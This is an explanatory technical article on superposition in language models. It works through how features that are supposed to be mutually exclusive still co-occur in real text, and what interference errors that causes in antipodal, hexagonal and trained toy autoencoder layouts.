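# Interference costs when supposedly exclusive features co-occur in real text

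## What it means for two features to exclude each other

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property of text that a language model's internal state reflects, such as that the text is in French, that a word names a month, or that a sentence concerns a bank. A network usually has many more features than dimensions to hold them, so features share dimensions, and one feature can then interfere with the reading of another. In theory, this interference does the least harm when the features that share dimensions are never active at the same time. Alternatives such as the months of the year or the meanings of one word seem like good candidates for sharing, since no date falls in both January and February. But real text contains ambiguous words, passages in two languages and sentences about several people, and any of these may activate two supposedly exclusive features together.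 How much harm this does depends on what "exclusive" means, and the word can refer to at least three different claims.

### Features, directions and interference

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) at each token's position. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the layers communicate through a running vector at each position called the residual stream. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers, which each layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers move information between positions, while the other main kind of layer, the MLP, works on each position separately. The vector at one token can therefore hold information about both that token and much earlier words.

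Features also vary in scope. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* gives the examples of a token being the last one in the phrase "Eiffel Tower" and a whole text being Python code.

The usual working assumption, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out at length, is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors. If features A and B are active with strengths x_A and x_B, and their directions are w_A and w_B, the vector is

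x_A·w_A + x_B·w_B.

To read off A, a later layer takes the dot product of this vector with w_A, which measures how far the vector points that way. With directions of length 1, the reading is

x_A + c·x_B, where c = w_A·w_B.

The leftover term, c·x_B, is the interference of B with A. When the two directions are at right angles (orthogonal), c is zero and the reading is exact. But an n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually orthogonal directions, and a model may well have 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and only 768 dimensions in its residual stream (Nanda's figures). Storing more features than dimensions is called superposition. It is feasible because the number of almost orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so c can stay small for most pairs.

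Networks can filter out small interference, often with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose c is 0.3. When B is active at strength 1 and A is absent, the raw reading of A is 0.3, which is a false alarm. Subtracting 0.3 before the ReLU (a negative bias) brings it to zero. If c is negative, the ReLU removes the false alarm without a bias.

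Interference can be helpful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress lists of the words in stretches of Wikipedia text, and found that the presence of "December" raised the reading of "Christmas". Because the two words tend to appear together, this change was usually in the right direction. In large models, interference mostly makes researchers' work harder. Overlapping features also produce spurious connections between one layer's features and the next, and Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, suggest, with low confidence, that these may be the main obstacle to analysing a model as a whole.

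Researchers often look for features in a trained model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each unit the SAE learns is called a latent, and it may or may not match a feature the model uses.

### Siblings, and the assumption that they exclude each other

Sibling features represent alternatives under one broader concept. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park, Choe and colleagues, gives the example of "mammal", "bird", "reptile" and "fish", which are siblings under "animal"; "dog" is one level down, under "mammal". The senses of one word are also siblings. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a latent that responded both to "flash" as a brief appearance and to Flash, the Adobe software. A second SAE, trained with a penalty meant to break up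 such mixtures, had a separate latent for each sense.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) build an artificial dataset for testing SAEs in which sibling features are never active together. Each sample stands for one activation vector, and if several children of the same parent would fire in it, the generator picks one at random and switches the others off. This rule covers 10,880 of the 16,384 features in their standard setup. They note that a single entity cannot be both a dog and a bird, but a vector inside a language model need not describe only one entity.

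Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, take the same step when arguing about real models. They call a group of features mutually exclusive if at most one of them occurs at a time, and expect a model to superpose such features "because the concepts they represent are mutually exclusive in the real world". They think this property is pervasive. For example, if the subject of a sentence is "Alice", it cannot be "Bob". The argument may well be right for many groups of features, but it infers a fact about activations from a fact about the world, and features could be active together even when the concepts they represent exclude each other.

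### Three claims under one name

"January and February exclude each other" could mean that the two concepts cannot both be true of one thing, that they do not appear together in some stretch of text, or that a network's features for them are not active together at one token. The first is a claim about concepts, the second about texts and the third about activations, and any of them can be true while another is false.

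A month cannot be both January and February, but a long enough stretch of text can mention both. Prieto and colleagues found that January appears in the same 20-record block of Wikipedia text (a record is a line or paragraph) with February more often than with August. Even so, features for "the current word is January" and "the current word is February" cannot both be active at the same token, because there is only one current word.

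Features for two senses of "bank" may be active together even when the senses are exclusive as concepts and only one of them occurs in the text. For example, a story might open with "We met outside the bank" and then talk only about money. No bank in the story is both a lender and a riverside, and the riverside sense never comes up. But a model that processes text from left to right has only processed five words when it reaches "bank", so it may activate features for both senses. In "The river bank flooded, so the savings bank closed", both senses appear in one sentence, but the word before each "bank" settles its meaning, so a model could activate only the matching feature each time.

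Whether two features exclude each other depends on exactly what each one represents. "Alice and Bob left" has both people as its subject, so Huang and Hahn's example of Alice and Bob holds only where the subject is one person. If the next sentence starts with "They", attention layers can bring information about both people to that one position. Features for "the current token is Alice" and "the current token is Bob" are always exclusive, but "the current token is Bob" and "the preceding token is Alice" can be active together. This may do no harm. Huang and Hahn found that one layer of GPT-2 Small, an older language model, held the current token, the preceding token, the position and the topic in separate subspaces (separate groups of dimensions), so names in different roles need not share the same directions.

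Features whose concepts are compatible may also never activate together. One person may be "she" in one sentence and part of "they" in the next. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports two latents in an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one for "they" and one for "he/she", that never fired together in the sample. Their directions are close to parallel (a cosine of 0.759, where 1 would mean identical). The usual measure of co-occurrence here is the Jaccard index, the number of inputs on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does, and it was zero for this pair. Other exclusions reflect what people usually write. Gurnee and colleagues treat Python code and romance novels as mutually exclusive contexts, which is reasonable, although a romance novel could include Python code.

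Whether two features exclude each other also depends on the unit of text. Features that are never active in the same document are never active in the same sentence or at the same token, but features that are never active at the same token may still be active in the same document. A co-occurrence rate, the share of inputs on which two given features are both active, therefore means little unless the unit is stated. Interference happens within one vector, at one position and one layer, so the token matters most directly. Wider units matter too, because attention can bring information from separate parts of the text into a single position. The term "mutually exclusive" is therefore best kept for the claim that two features' activations never occur together in a stated unit of text and at a stated place in the network.

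Sibling latents in a learned dictionary may fail this test badly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) arranged the latents of SAEs for two image models, CLIP and DINO, into hierarchies. Around 1,700 latents on CLIP and 700 on DINO had a Jaccard index above 0.5 with their closest sibling. Many of these may be near-duplicates of one feature, which would make them poor evidence about true alternatives such as months.

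### Alternating and simultaneous interference

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference, and the distinction shows why co-occurrence matters so much. Alternating interference is the error that can occur when one of two overlapping features is active and the other is not. If B is active and A is not, the reading of A must stay low. Simultaneous interference is the error that can occur when both are active. In that case, the reading of A must show that A is present without overstating its strength.

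The earlier example, with c = 0.3 and a bias of −0.3, shows the difference. Let each feature be off (0) or on (1), and scale the filtered reading so that A alone gives 1.

| Active features | Raw reading of A | Filtered and rescaled reading | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1.3 | 1.43 | 1 |

The filter removes the interference from B alone by cutting off low readings. It cannot correct the reading when A and B are both active, because it would have to give the same output for medium and high readings but a different one for low readings. A function that rises and then levels off could do this. The ReLU and the GELU, a smoother version common in transformers, both keep rising, and Gurnee and colleagues consider the task much harder for such functions. If c were −0.3, B would instead weaken the reading of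 A. At the extreme, two features stored as exact opposites (an antipodal pair) cancel when both are active at equal strength.

If A and B are independent and each is active on a share p of inputs, exactly one is active on 2p(1−p) of inputs, causing alternating interference, and both are active on p², causing simultaneous interference. For rare features, the first share is roughly proportional to p. Nanda calculates that when p = 1%, a shared direction is useful about 2% of the time and fails 0.01% of the time. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the benefit of storing a feature is also proportional to p, so making features rarer reduces that benefit and alternating interference at about the same rate, but reduces simultaneous interference faster. They infer that simultaneous interference mostly determines whether a network uses superposition.

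Mutually exclusive features are never active on the same input, whereas two independent features, each active on a share p of inputs, are both active on p² of them. The advantage of exclusivity is therefore p², which is negligible for features active on 1% of inputs and considerable for features active on 30%, where independent features would coincide 9% of the time. Siblings that are only "nearly exclusive" can coincide more often than independent features. If siblings A and B are each active on 1% of inputs, and B is active on one in twenty of the inputs where A is active, then both are active on 0.05% of inputs. That is five times the rate for independent features, so these siblings would be worse to pair than two unrelated features.

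There is some evidence that the readings affect what a model produces. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) reports that interference among the features being combined predicts language models' errors on combined concepts, once large-scale structure in the vectors is controlled for.

The clearest example of exclusivity in language is the n-gram, a sequence of n tokens. Only one two-token sequence can end at the current token, so "social security" and "prime factors" cannot both end there, although a vocabulary of 50,000 allows 2.5 billion possible pairs. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons (single units in the MLP layers) that respond to 21 such compounds. They found many that separated a compound from its parts almost perfectly, but the same neurons also fired on a wide range of unrelated sequences. For "social security", adding up three neurons from one layer gave nearly perfect separation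 from everything else they observed. Combining neurons thus controls alternating interference, and simultaneous interference never arises because the compounds are exclusive. They note that this exclusivity holds only for the current token. Both phrases could appear in one paragraph, and a later position might then carry traces of both.

### Four ways exclusivity breaks

Features that represent something other than the current token's identity are not guaranteed to exclude each other. Exclusivity can fail because of ambiguity, uncertainty between alternatives, the presence of several entities, or items and passages that mix categories.

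An ambiguous token such as "bank" has two readings, and features for both are active. Words can be ambiguous in grammar as well as meaning. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) finds groups of latents that go with particular parts of speech but are "not category-exclusive". Latents for nouns and verbs overlap on words that can be either, and latents for conjunctions and prepositions overlap on words such as "after" and "since".

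Under uncertainty, every word so far may be clear, but the text has not yet established some fact, such as whether the next word will be "he" or "she". Nanda expects a model to weigh the evidence in such cases and represent its strength, which could leave two sibling features partly active at once. The table's on-or-off picture would then be too simple, since a weak reading could mean either interference or uncertainty.

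Supposedly exclusive features can co-occur when a text mentions several entities, even if the category of each entity is certain. In "The dog chased the bird", each animal belongs to one category, but a vector that summarises the scene may need the features for both categories.

Mixed category is the only case where the conceptual claim itself can be false. A houseboat, for example, is both a dwelling and a vessel. Passages can also mix categories, and it is hard to predict which features will respond to the mixture. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron for French text that also fired on French names in other languages, while many of their neurons for programming code stopped firing inside code comments.

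## What happens when two features that share a direction are active together

When two features that share a direction are active together, their readings can cancel, come out too high, or be replaced by a reading for a third feature that is absent. Two arrangements small enough to work through by hand produce all of these errors. Both use a tied autoencoder, a network that compresses a list of feature strengths into a shorter vector and uses the same directions to recover the list. Elhage and colleagues used such networks to study superposition.

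If feature j has strength x_j and direction w_j, the compressed vector h is the sum of x_j·w_j over all features. The reading of feature i is then

ReLU( |w_i|²·x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j)·x_j + b_i ).

Prieto and colleagues call the first term the signal and the sum the interference. The term b_i is the bias. With two features, directions of length 1 and no bias, the input to the ReLU is x_A + c·x_B, as in the previous section.

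The usual measure of damage is squared error, the sum over all features of the squared difference between the reading and the true strength. Missing a feature that is active at strength 1 adds 1 to the error, and so does reading an absent feature at 1. If two features co-occur at rate q, the expected error from their co-occurrence is q times the average error when both are active.

When two features rarely occur together, their interference can add little to a network's total error even if the damage is severe each time. Elhage and colleagues split the total error of a toy network by the number of active features, and show that when features are rare, inputs with one active feature or none dominate the total. Training therefore mostly rewards handling single features well. If a group of features is mutually exclusive in the training data, training does not reward handling two of them together.

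### Opposite directions on one line

Suppose A and B form an antipodal pair in a single dimension, with w_A = 1, w_B = −1 and no bias. Then h = x_A − x_B, and the two readings are ReLU(x_A − x_B) and ReLU(x_B − x_A). If only A is active, at any strength, A's reading is exactly x_A and B's is ReLU(−x_A) = 0.

The ReLU is essential here. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that the best linear readout of two features that share a direction explains only half the variance of each, however rare the features are.

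If A and B are both active at strength 1, they cancel, so the vector and both readings are zero and the squared error is 2. A positive bias could raise the readings, but it would also raise them when neither feature is active, which is by far the most common case for rare features.

Cancellation is only partial when the strengths differ. With A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, the vector is 0.3, so the readout is 0.3 for A and 0 for B. In general, the weaker feature reads as 0 and the stronger one is reduced by the weaker one's strength. Both errors equal the smaller strength, so the total squared error is 2·min(x_A, x_B)². If the strengths are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the smaller strength m has density 2(1 − m), and the average of m² is 1/6. The expected squared error when both features are active is therefore 2 × 1/6 = 1/3, much less than the 2 for features at full strength.

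The table compares sharing a direction with the alternatives for a network that has only one dimension, to show whether sharing is worth the interference. It assumes that each feature is active on a fraction p of inputs, and that both are active on a fraction q.

| Arrangement | Expected error, strengths 0 or 1 | Expected error, strengths uniform on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| A and B in opposite directions | 2q | q/3 |
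| Only A stored, B always reads 0 | p | p/3 |
| Only A stored, B always reads its average | p − p² | p/3 − p²/4 |
| A and B in the same direction, length 1/√2 | p − q | p/3 − q/4 |

With uniform strengths and no bias, the loss is q/3 from sharing and p/3 from dropping B. Since q cannot exceed p, sharing is never worse, and the two losses are equal only if A is active whenever B is. With on/off features, sharing beats dropping B only if q < p/2, meaning that A is active on fewer than half of the inputs where B is. For independent features, q is p², so the condition becomes p < 1/2, the threshold Shi and colleagues give. They also note that reading the dropped feature at its average would be better than reading it at zero. Compared with that alternative, sharing is better only if p < 1/3.

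When the features often occur together, the main alternative to opposite directions is storing both in the same direction. A network that does this cannot distinguish A from B, but it handles the two together well. In a comment published with the paper by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly for a network without bias. He found that nearly equal weights of about 1/√2 can be the best solution when both features are common and important. In the table, opposite directions on a single line do better than this only if A accompanies B on fewer than a third of B's inputs with on/off strengths, or fewer than four sevenths with uniform strengths. In the earlier example, one sibling was active on one in twenty of the other's inputs, which is far below either threshold, so opposite directions are still better for that pair.

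*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the same comparison for any distribution of strengths. The gain from adding a feature opposite an existing one is the variance of the new feature, and the loss is the probability that both are active times the expected squared error. For rare independent features, the loss is far smaller than the gain, for the reason given in the previous section, so adding the feature is always a net gain. But if A is active on a fixed fraction r of B's inputs, then q = r·p, and making the features rarer shrinks the gain and the loss at about the same rate, so rarity alone does not make adding the feature worthwhile.

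Cancellation also occurs in small trained networks. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied 100 autoencoders that each compressed 16 features into four dimensions, with A and B held in opposite directions. They trained the networks to stop outputting B, then restored B's original bias, which partly restored the output for B. The mean squared error for B was 0.223 over all inputs containing B, but 0.375 when A was also present. Strengths ranged from 0.2 to 1, so an output fixed at zero would have given an error of about 0.41. A does not account for all of the error, because an antipodal pair with a dimension to itself would have had an error of about 0.25, and here 14 other features shared the same four dimensions.

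### Six directions in a plane

A plane can hold six features, A to F, in directions of length 1 at 60° steps. Let the reading of feature i be

2·ReLU(w_i·h − 0.5).

This is the same formula as before, but with every direction lengthened to √2 and a bias of −1. Elhage and colleagues report a milder version of this adjustment in trained networks with five features in a plane. Those networks used a slight negative bias and longer directions to compensate.

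If only A is active, at strength 1, then w_A·h = 1 and A reads 1. The dot product is 0.5 for its neighbours B and F, which the bias reduces to zero, and negative for the other three features. Six mutually exclusive on/off features can therefore fit in two dimensions without any error. The arrangement works less well for features of varying strength, because the bias also reduces A's own reading to zero at any strength up to 0.5.

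When two features are active together, the error depends on the angle between them. Of the 15 possible pairs, six are neighbours, six are 120° apart and three point in opposite directions.

| Active pair | Both at strength 1 | Squared error | Second feature at 0.5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (60°) | A reads 2, B reads 2 | 2 | A reads 1.5, B reads 1 | 0.5 |
| A and C (120°) | B reads 1, A and C read 0 | 3 | A reads 0.5, B reads 0.5, C reads 0 | 0.75 |
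| A and D (180°) | All read 0 | 2 | All read 0 | 1.25 |

Neighbours strengthen each other, because each adds 0.5 to the other's dot product, which the factor of 2 turns into an excess of 1. Opposites cancel, as they do on a line. The vectors for A and C add up to exactly w_B, so B reads 1 although it is absent, while A and C, which are present, read 0. For example, if A, B and C stood for "dog", "fish" and "bird", a vector summarising "The dog chased the bird" would read as "fish".

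Averaged over the 15 pairs, the squared error at full strength is (6×2 + 6×3 + 3×2)/15 = 2.4. A network that stored none of the six features would have an error of only 2 on the same inputs, so when two features coincide, the hexagon does worse on average than storing nothing. Squared error may overstate the harm between neighbours, though. If a later layer only uses which features are present, the neighbours' readings of 2 and 2 are good enough, whereas when A and C are active together, both are missed and another feature is falsely detected.

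These outcomes are less clear-cut when the features have unequal strengths. Suppose that A stays at 1 while C rises from 0 to s. A then reads 1 − s, B reads s although it is absent, and C reads 0 even at full strength. The squared error is 3s², so a weakly active C adds little error. Opposites interfere more, because A reads 1 − 2s when D is at strength s. D can therefore reduce A's reading to 0 at half of A's strength. On a line without a bias, B would have to match A's full strength to do this.

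Fewer features in the plane would mean smaller errors. Shi and colleagues describe three features at 120° to each other, read with a plain ReLU and no bias. When only one feature is active, its reading is exact at any strength. If two are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5, for a squared error of 0.5. But if all three are active at equal strength, their vectors sum to zero and every feature reads 0.

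The number of pairs that can clash also grows as more features share a plane. If every pair in the hexagon co-occurs at rate q, and three features are never active together, the expected cost is 15 × 2.4 × q = 36q. The same plane could instead hold four of the features as two antipodal pairs on orthogonal lines. Only two pairs could then clash, for an expected cost of 4q, and dropping the other two features would add 2p. The hexagon is better only if 36q < 4q + 2p, or q < p/16. In other words, any other given feature must be active on fewer than one in sixteen of the inputs where a feature is active. An antipodal pair of on/off features beats dropping one of them at any rate up to one in two, so the hexagon depends much more on exclusivity. Elhage and colleagues remark that their trained networks do not arrange six independent features in a hexagon.

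### Why nothing flags the error

When A and C are both active in the hexagon, the vector is the same as for B alone, so a later layer that receives only this vector cannot tell the two cases apart. Shi and colleagues make the general point that no decoder, however complex, can distinguish two inputs that produce the same vector. Features that point in opposite directions have the same problem, because they sum to the vector for an empty input.

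When two features point in opposite directions along the same line, different combinations of strengths can produce the same vector. Samanta and colleagues point out that A at 0.6 with B at 0.3 gives the same vector as A alone at 0.3. Any readout of B from that vector gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one.

Capping every reading at 1 would completely correct over-reading, at least for on/off features. The vector for A and B together is longer than any single feature's vector and points between the two directions, so no single feature could have produced it. The cap would reduce the mean damage over the 15 pairs from 2.4 to 1.6. The remaining 1.6 comes from cancellation and false readings, which no cap can repair.

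These collisions follow from how a network makes room for extra features. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) attributes that room to combinations of features that rarely occur. If n features could combine freely, a network would need distinct vectors for exponentially many combinations. When most combinations are rare, they leave "holes" that can hold other features. In the hexagon, B occupies the hole that A and C would need when active together. Two supposedly exclusive features that co-occur are therefore likely to produce a vector that already has a meaning, at least when features are packed this tightly.

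A later layer that treats the common vector as B would usually be correct. If B is active alone on 1% of inputs, and A and C are active together on 0.05%, then B is the correct interpretation about 95% of the time. For an antipodal pair of on/off features, the readings are wrong on every input where both features are active, but average scores can still be high. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, the readings explain 99% of each feature's variance when the features are independent, and 95% when they coincide five times as often.

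Neuroscientists and brain modellers have long worried about a similar ambiguity, called the "superposition catastrophe". Garagnani (2024), in *On the ability of standard and brain-constrained deep neural networks to support cognitive superposition*, gives the example of a green apple and a yellow pear, whose vectors may add up to the same total as those of a yellow apple and a green pear. This ambiguity differs somewhat from the hexagon's problem, in which the readings themselves are wrong. If "green", "yellow", "apple" and "pear" had four orthogonal directions, all four readings would be correct, but they would not show which colour belonged to which fruit.

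Garagnani argues that standard feed-forward networks are generally unable to keep combined items distinct, because infinitely many pairs of vectors add up to any given total. This seems too strong for stored features, because a network only needs to distinguish a total from those produced by other combinations of the directions it uses. With enough dimensions, those totals can differ.

### Separating the cases

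Compressed sensing studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. *Exact reconstruction of gene regulatory networks using compressive sensing* states that if every set of 2s directions is linearly independent (no direction in the set is a weighted sum of the others), then the vector uniquely determines any combination of up to s active features. To guarantee this for pairs, every set of four directions must be independent, which requires at least four dimensions. The guarantee also assumes a decoder that searches for the combination with the fewest active features, which is much stronger than a single layer with a ReLU. This search is intractable in general, although there are good approximations.

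Even so, adding a third dimension reduces the mean damage at full strength from 2.4 to 0.4. Suppose A, C and E tilt upwards out of the hexagon's plane and B, D and F tilt downwards, all keeping length 1, until A, C and E are at right angles to each other. The six directions then form an octahedron, with three opposite pairs (A with D, B with E, C with F) on three orthogonal lines. ReLU readings without a bias are now exact for 12 of the 15 pairs, at any strengths, so A and C together no longer produce a reading for B. Only the three opposite pairs still cancel. If some pairs co-occur less often than others, making those pairs the opposites reduces the expected damage further.

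For a single antipodal pair, a second dimension allows A and B to have orthogonal directions, which removes the error but no longer saves a dimension. Tilting the directions slightly away from exact opposites is enough to make both strengths recoverable in principle, but recovering them can amplify noise. Samanta and colleagues prove that a linear map that preserves A's direction and erases B's must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the cosine between the two directions. The factor is about 2.3 when ρ is −0.9 and about 7 when ρ is −0.99. Interference from other features can grow by the same factor, so almost opposite features may be barely easier to separate in practice than exact opposites.

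Context can also separate the cases, provided that the network stores it outside the shared directions. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons, each responding to one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. If the residual stream also records which kind of text this is, later layers can use that to determine which feature made each neuron fire. Similarly, a direction at right angles to the hexagon might indicate that a text is about land animals and birds. A neuron in a later layer could respond only when this direction and the vector for "fish" are both active, and write "dog" and "bird" in directions of their own.

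A network would presumably learn this correction only if such cases came up often enough in training to justify using a neuron for it. It would also need the context to favour one interpretation. In a story about a dog, a bird and a fish pond, the context would not settle whether the vector stands for "fish" or "dog and bird", since both are equally plausible.

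## Trained toy networks with exclusive and partly exclusive features

The previous section used hand-chosen layouts. Training a small network on artificial data shows which layouts gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights to reduce error, produces. The experimenter can also control which features occur together and how often. Most experimenters have used only the two extremes, in which siblings always or never co-occur. Evidence about intermediate cases comes mainly from networks trained on real words and from older research on short-term memory.

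### Always together or never together

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues compared features that always occur together with features that never do, using tied autoencoders like those in the previous section. In their basic data, each feature was inactive with a fixed probability and otherwise had a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In a "correlated" set, a single random draw determined whether all the features were active or all were inactive, although their strengths still varied independently. This was meant to resemble cases like an image classifier's features for fur, ears and eyes, which tend to appear together. In an "anticorrelated" set, the draw determined whether the whole set was inactive or one randomly chosen feature was active, so the features were mutually exclusive.

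They then trained several networks to store two sets of two features in two dimensions, so that every feature's direction could be plotted. The networks put features that excluded each other in opposite directions and put features that always co-occurred at right angles, so each co-occurring feature was opposite one from the other set.

The error formulas from the previous section explain both results. With uniform strengths, an antipodal pair has an expected error of q/3, where q is the pair's co-occurrence rate. If each set is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, the two pairs' combined expected errors are as follows.

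| Data | Opposites from the same set | Opposites from different sets |
|---|---|---|
| Members always co-occur | 0.033 | 0.0017 |
| Members never co-occur | 0 | 0.0004 |

In both cases training found the layout with the lower loss, but separating features that always co-occur reduces the loss about 75 times as much as pairing features that never do. Training should therefore quite reliably separate features that often co-occur, while its tendency to pair exclusive features is weaker and other pressures could override it more easily.

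A plane cannot hold three correlated pairs of features at right angles to one another. The six features instead formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side, so that they strengthened each other's readings rather than cancelling them. When features were active more often, some pairs each merged into a single direction that represented the sum of the two features. No pair merged when features were active on less than about 5% of inputs, one merged at 5–15%, two at 15–20%, and all three at 25–50%. At higher rates the solution resembled principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the data vary most.

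According to Elhage and colleagues, correlated features are orthogonal if there is room, side by side if there is not, and merged as a last resort. They also trained a larger network with two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. Twenty directions cannot all be orthogonal in ten dimensions, but those within each set nearly were, so most of the overlap was between sets. If large models do the same, supposedly exclusive features that often co-occur in training text may already have nearly orthogonal directions, and interference would be a problem mainly for combinations that were rare in training.

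If co-occurrence determines which features share directions, separately trained networks should agree on the layout. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) tests this with ten networks for each kind of input correlation. It measures how well the angles between class directions in one network match those in another, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For six classes in two dimensions, average agreement was 0.18 with uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 with correlations within pairs of classes and 0.92 with correlations across all the classes. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, it was 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. Pairwise correlations probably matter less in the larger network because they directly constrain only 45 of its 4,005 angles. Knowing that two features exclude each other may therefore help predict the angle between them but very little of the rest of the layout.

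### Groups with one active member

In a 2026 ICLR paper, Huang and Hahn argue that mutual exclusivity could be a more fundamental condition for superposition than sparsity (each feature being active only rarely). Exclusivity holds within particular groups of features, rather than applying to all features alike as sparsity does. They also expect a network to represent different groups in orthogonal subspaces, because features from different groups occur together.

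The toy network compresses 40 features, split into two groups of 20, into 12 dimensions. On each input, each group has a 0.25 probability of being inactive. Otherwise, one randomly chosen feature in the group is active, with a strength between 0 and 1. After training, feature directions overlapped within each group, but every direction in one group was orthogonal to every direction in the other. Each group occupied five dimensions, and the network left 0.059 of the variance unexplained.

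That remaining error cannot come from simultaneous interference, because two siblings are never active together. It comes from alternating interference, in which one active feature disturbs the readout of an inactive one. A tied ReLU network can read every feature correctly at every strength only if its biases are zero and no two feature directions have a positive dot product. At most 2n directions can meet this condition in n dimensions, so five dimensions can hold ten exclusive features exactly, but not 20.

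Huang and Hahn also varied how often a whole group was inactive. The table adds the share of inputs on which both groups are active, calculated from their settings.

| Probability that a group is silent | Inputs with both groups active | Variance unexplained | Directions of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.028 | Orthogonal |
| 0.25 | 56% | 0.059 | Orthogonal |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.028 | Orthogonal |
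| 0.75 | 6% | 0.035 | Slight overlap |

The groups began to overlap when they rarely co-occurred, as the theory predicts. But this series varies co-occurrence between groups but not within them. It also makes each feature rarer, from 5% of inputs in the first row to 1.25% in the last, so sparsity could explain part of the overlap. The higher error in the second row fits no obvious trend and may reflect differences in training.

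In another series, the 40 features formed two groups of five and two groups of 15. With ten dimensions, the two larger groups, whose features were each rarer, shared dimensions with each other, and the unexplained fraction of the variance was 0.166. This fell to 0.066 with 12 dimensions and 0.016 with 16. With 16, some features within the same group became orthogonal too. The network therefore made less use of exclusivity when it had more dimensions, presumably because even exclusive features are easier to read when they do not overlap.

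Exclusivity can replace sparsity in small groups of features. Two features that are each active on half of all inputs, but never together, fit on one line without error. However, the networks of Elhage and colleagues also superposed independent features, which sometimes co-occur, as long as they were sparse. Both conditions make co-occurrence rare, and that seems to be the basic requirement. The 40-feature network cannot separate the effects of exclusivity and sparsity, because 20 mutually exclusive features can be active on an average of at most 5% of inputs each, which makes them sparse too. A group of two or three frequent features would be a better test.

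Huang and Hahn used a separate network with five features in a plane to show what happens when exclusivity fails. The output was close to the input when one feature was active but quite different when two were, much as in the previous section's hexagon. In a regular pentagon without a bias, two features 144° apart, both with strength 1, are each read out as about 0.19, while the absent feature between them is read out as 0.62. Because the network is held fixed, the demonstration shows the damage from an unexpected combination but not how training would respond if that combination became common.

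They found the GPT-2 Small subspaces mentioned earlier by searching for a rotation of the activation space that splits it into parts, within which each activation lies close to its nearest neighbour. To test these subspaces, they replaced the contents of one at a time with those from an input that differed in a single respect, such as the preceding token or the name of the subject. They then scored how concentrated the effect on the output was in a few subspaces. The mean score was 0.71, against 0.21 for random subspaces and 0.56 for subspaces based on clusters of SAE latents. They consider any score above 0.6 satisfactory.

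This is good evidence that the model keeps some variables in fairly separate places, but much weaker evidence that the values of each variable exclude each other. Huang and Hahn point out a second justification for the method: it makes the subspaces as independent of one another as possible. This would apply even if exclusive groups did not strictly exist.

### Words that share a passage

In the experiments above, the experimenter chose which features were exclusive. Prieto and colleagues instead took co-occurrence from real text. They trained tied autoencoders on about 1.6 million word lists. Each list contains the words, out of 10,000 common ones, that appear in a 20-record block of Wikipedia, ignoring order and repetition (a "bag of words").

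Months are not exclusive in this setting, and calendar neighbours tend to share a block. The learned month directions reflected this by forming a circle in calendar order. No two of these directions were orthogonal, but a linear readout, with no ReLU to remove interference, still recovered 98% of the months' variance.

This is possible because overlap between correlated features can supply part of the correct reading. In the simplest case, two words always appear together and have the same direction, with length 1/√2. Each word contributes half of its own reading and half of the other's, so both readings are 1. More generally, if the data vary along no more directions than the network has dimensions, a linear autoencoder can reconstruct everything exactly. The interference from other active words on feature i then equals (1 − |w_i|²)·x_i, which is exactly the part of the reading that the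 feature's own direction does not supply. Real text only approximates this condition, so some harmful interference remains, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of it.

"Christmas" shows both mechanisms. When it is the only word in the list, the network outputs about 0.2 for it instead of 1. "December" and other associated words raise this output, and in 81% of the validation blocks that contain "Christmas", the interference brings the output closer to the correct value. But when the word appears in an unusual context, the output is too low. Similarly, the network can hardly reconstruct "Beatles" alone but reconstructs it fairly well among the band members' surnames.

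When a block mentions every month but not "Christmas", the reading for "Christmas" stays close to zero, even though "December" pushes it up. The months' directions form a circle, so months on the far side largely cancel the push from "December". This cancellation is useful because a list of all 12 months gives little information about the season. The months' own readings would cancel as well if the network stored them only in the plane of the circle. Prieto and colleagues found that the months' directions also vary outside that plane, which helps to keep the months distinct.

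The number of dimensions strongly affects the layout. Prieto and colleagues generated artificial data with 12 "months" whose correlations followed the calendar. With fewer than six dimensions, a ReLU network arranged the months in a circle, much as PCA would. With six to ten dimensions it arranged them in antipodal pairs, and with 12 it gave each month its own orthogonal direction. Six is the smallest number of dimensions that gives each of the six pairs its own line. With fewer, the network could not separate all the pairs and relied on the correlations instead.

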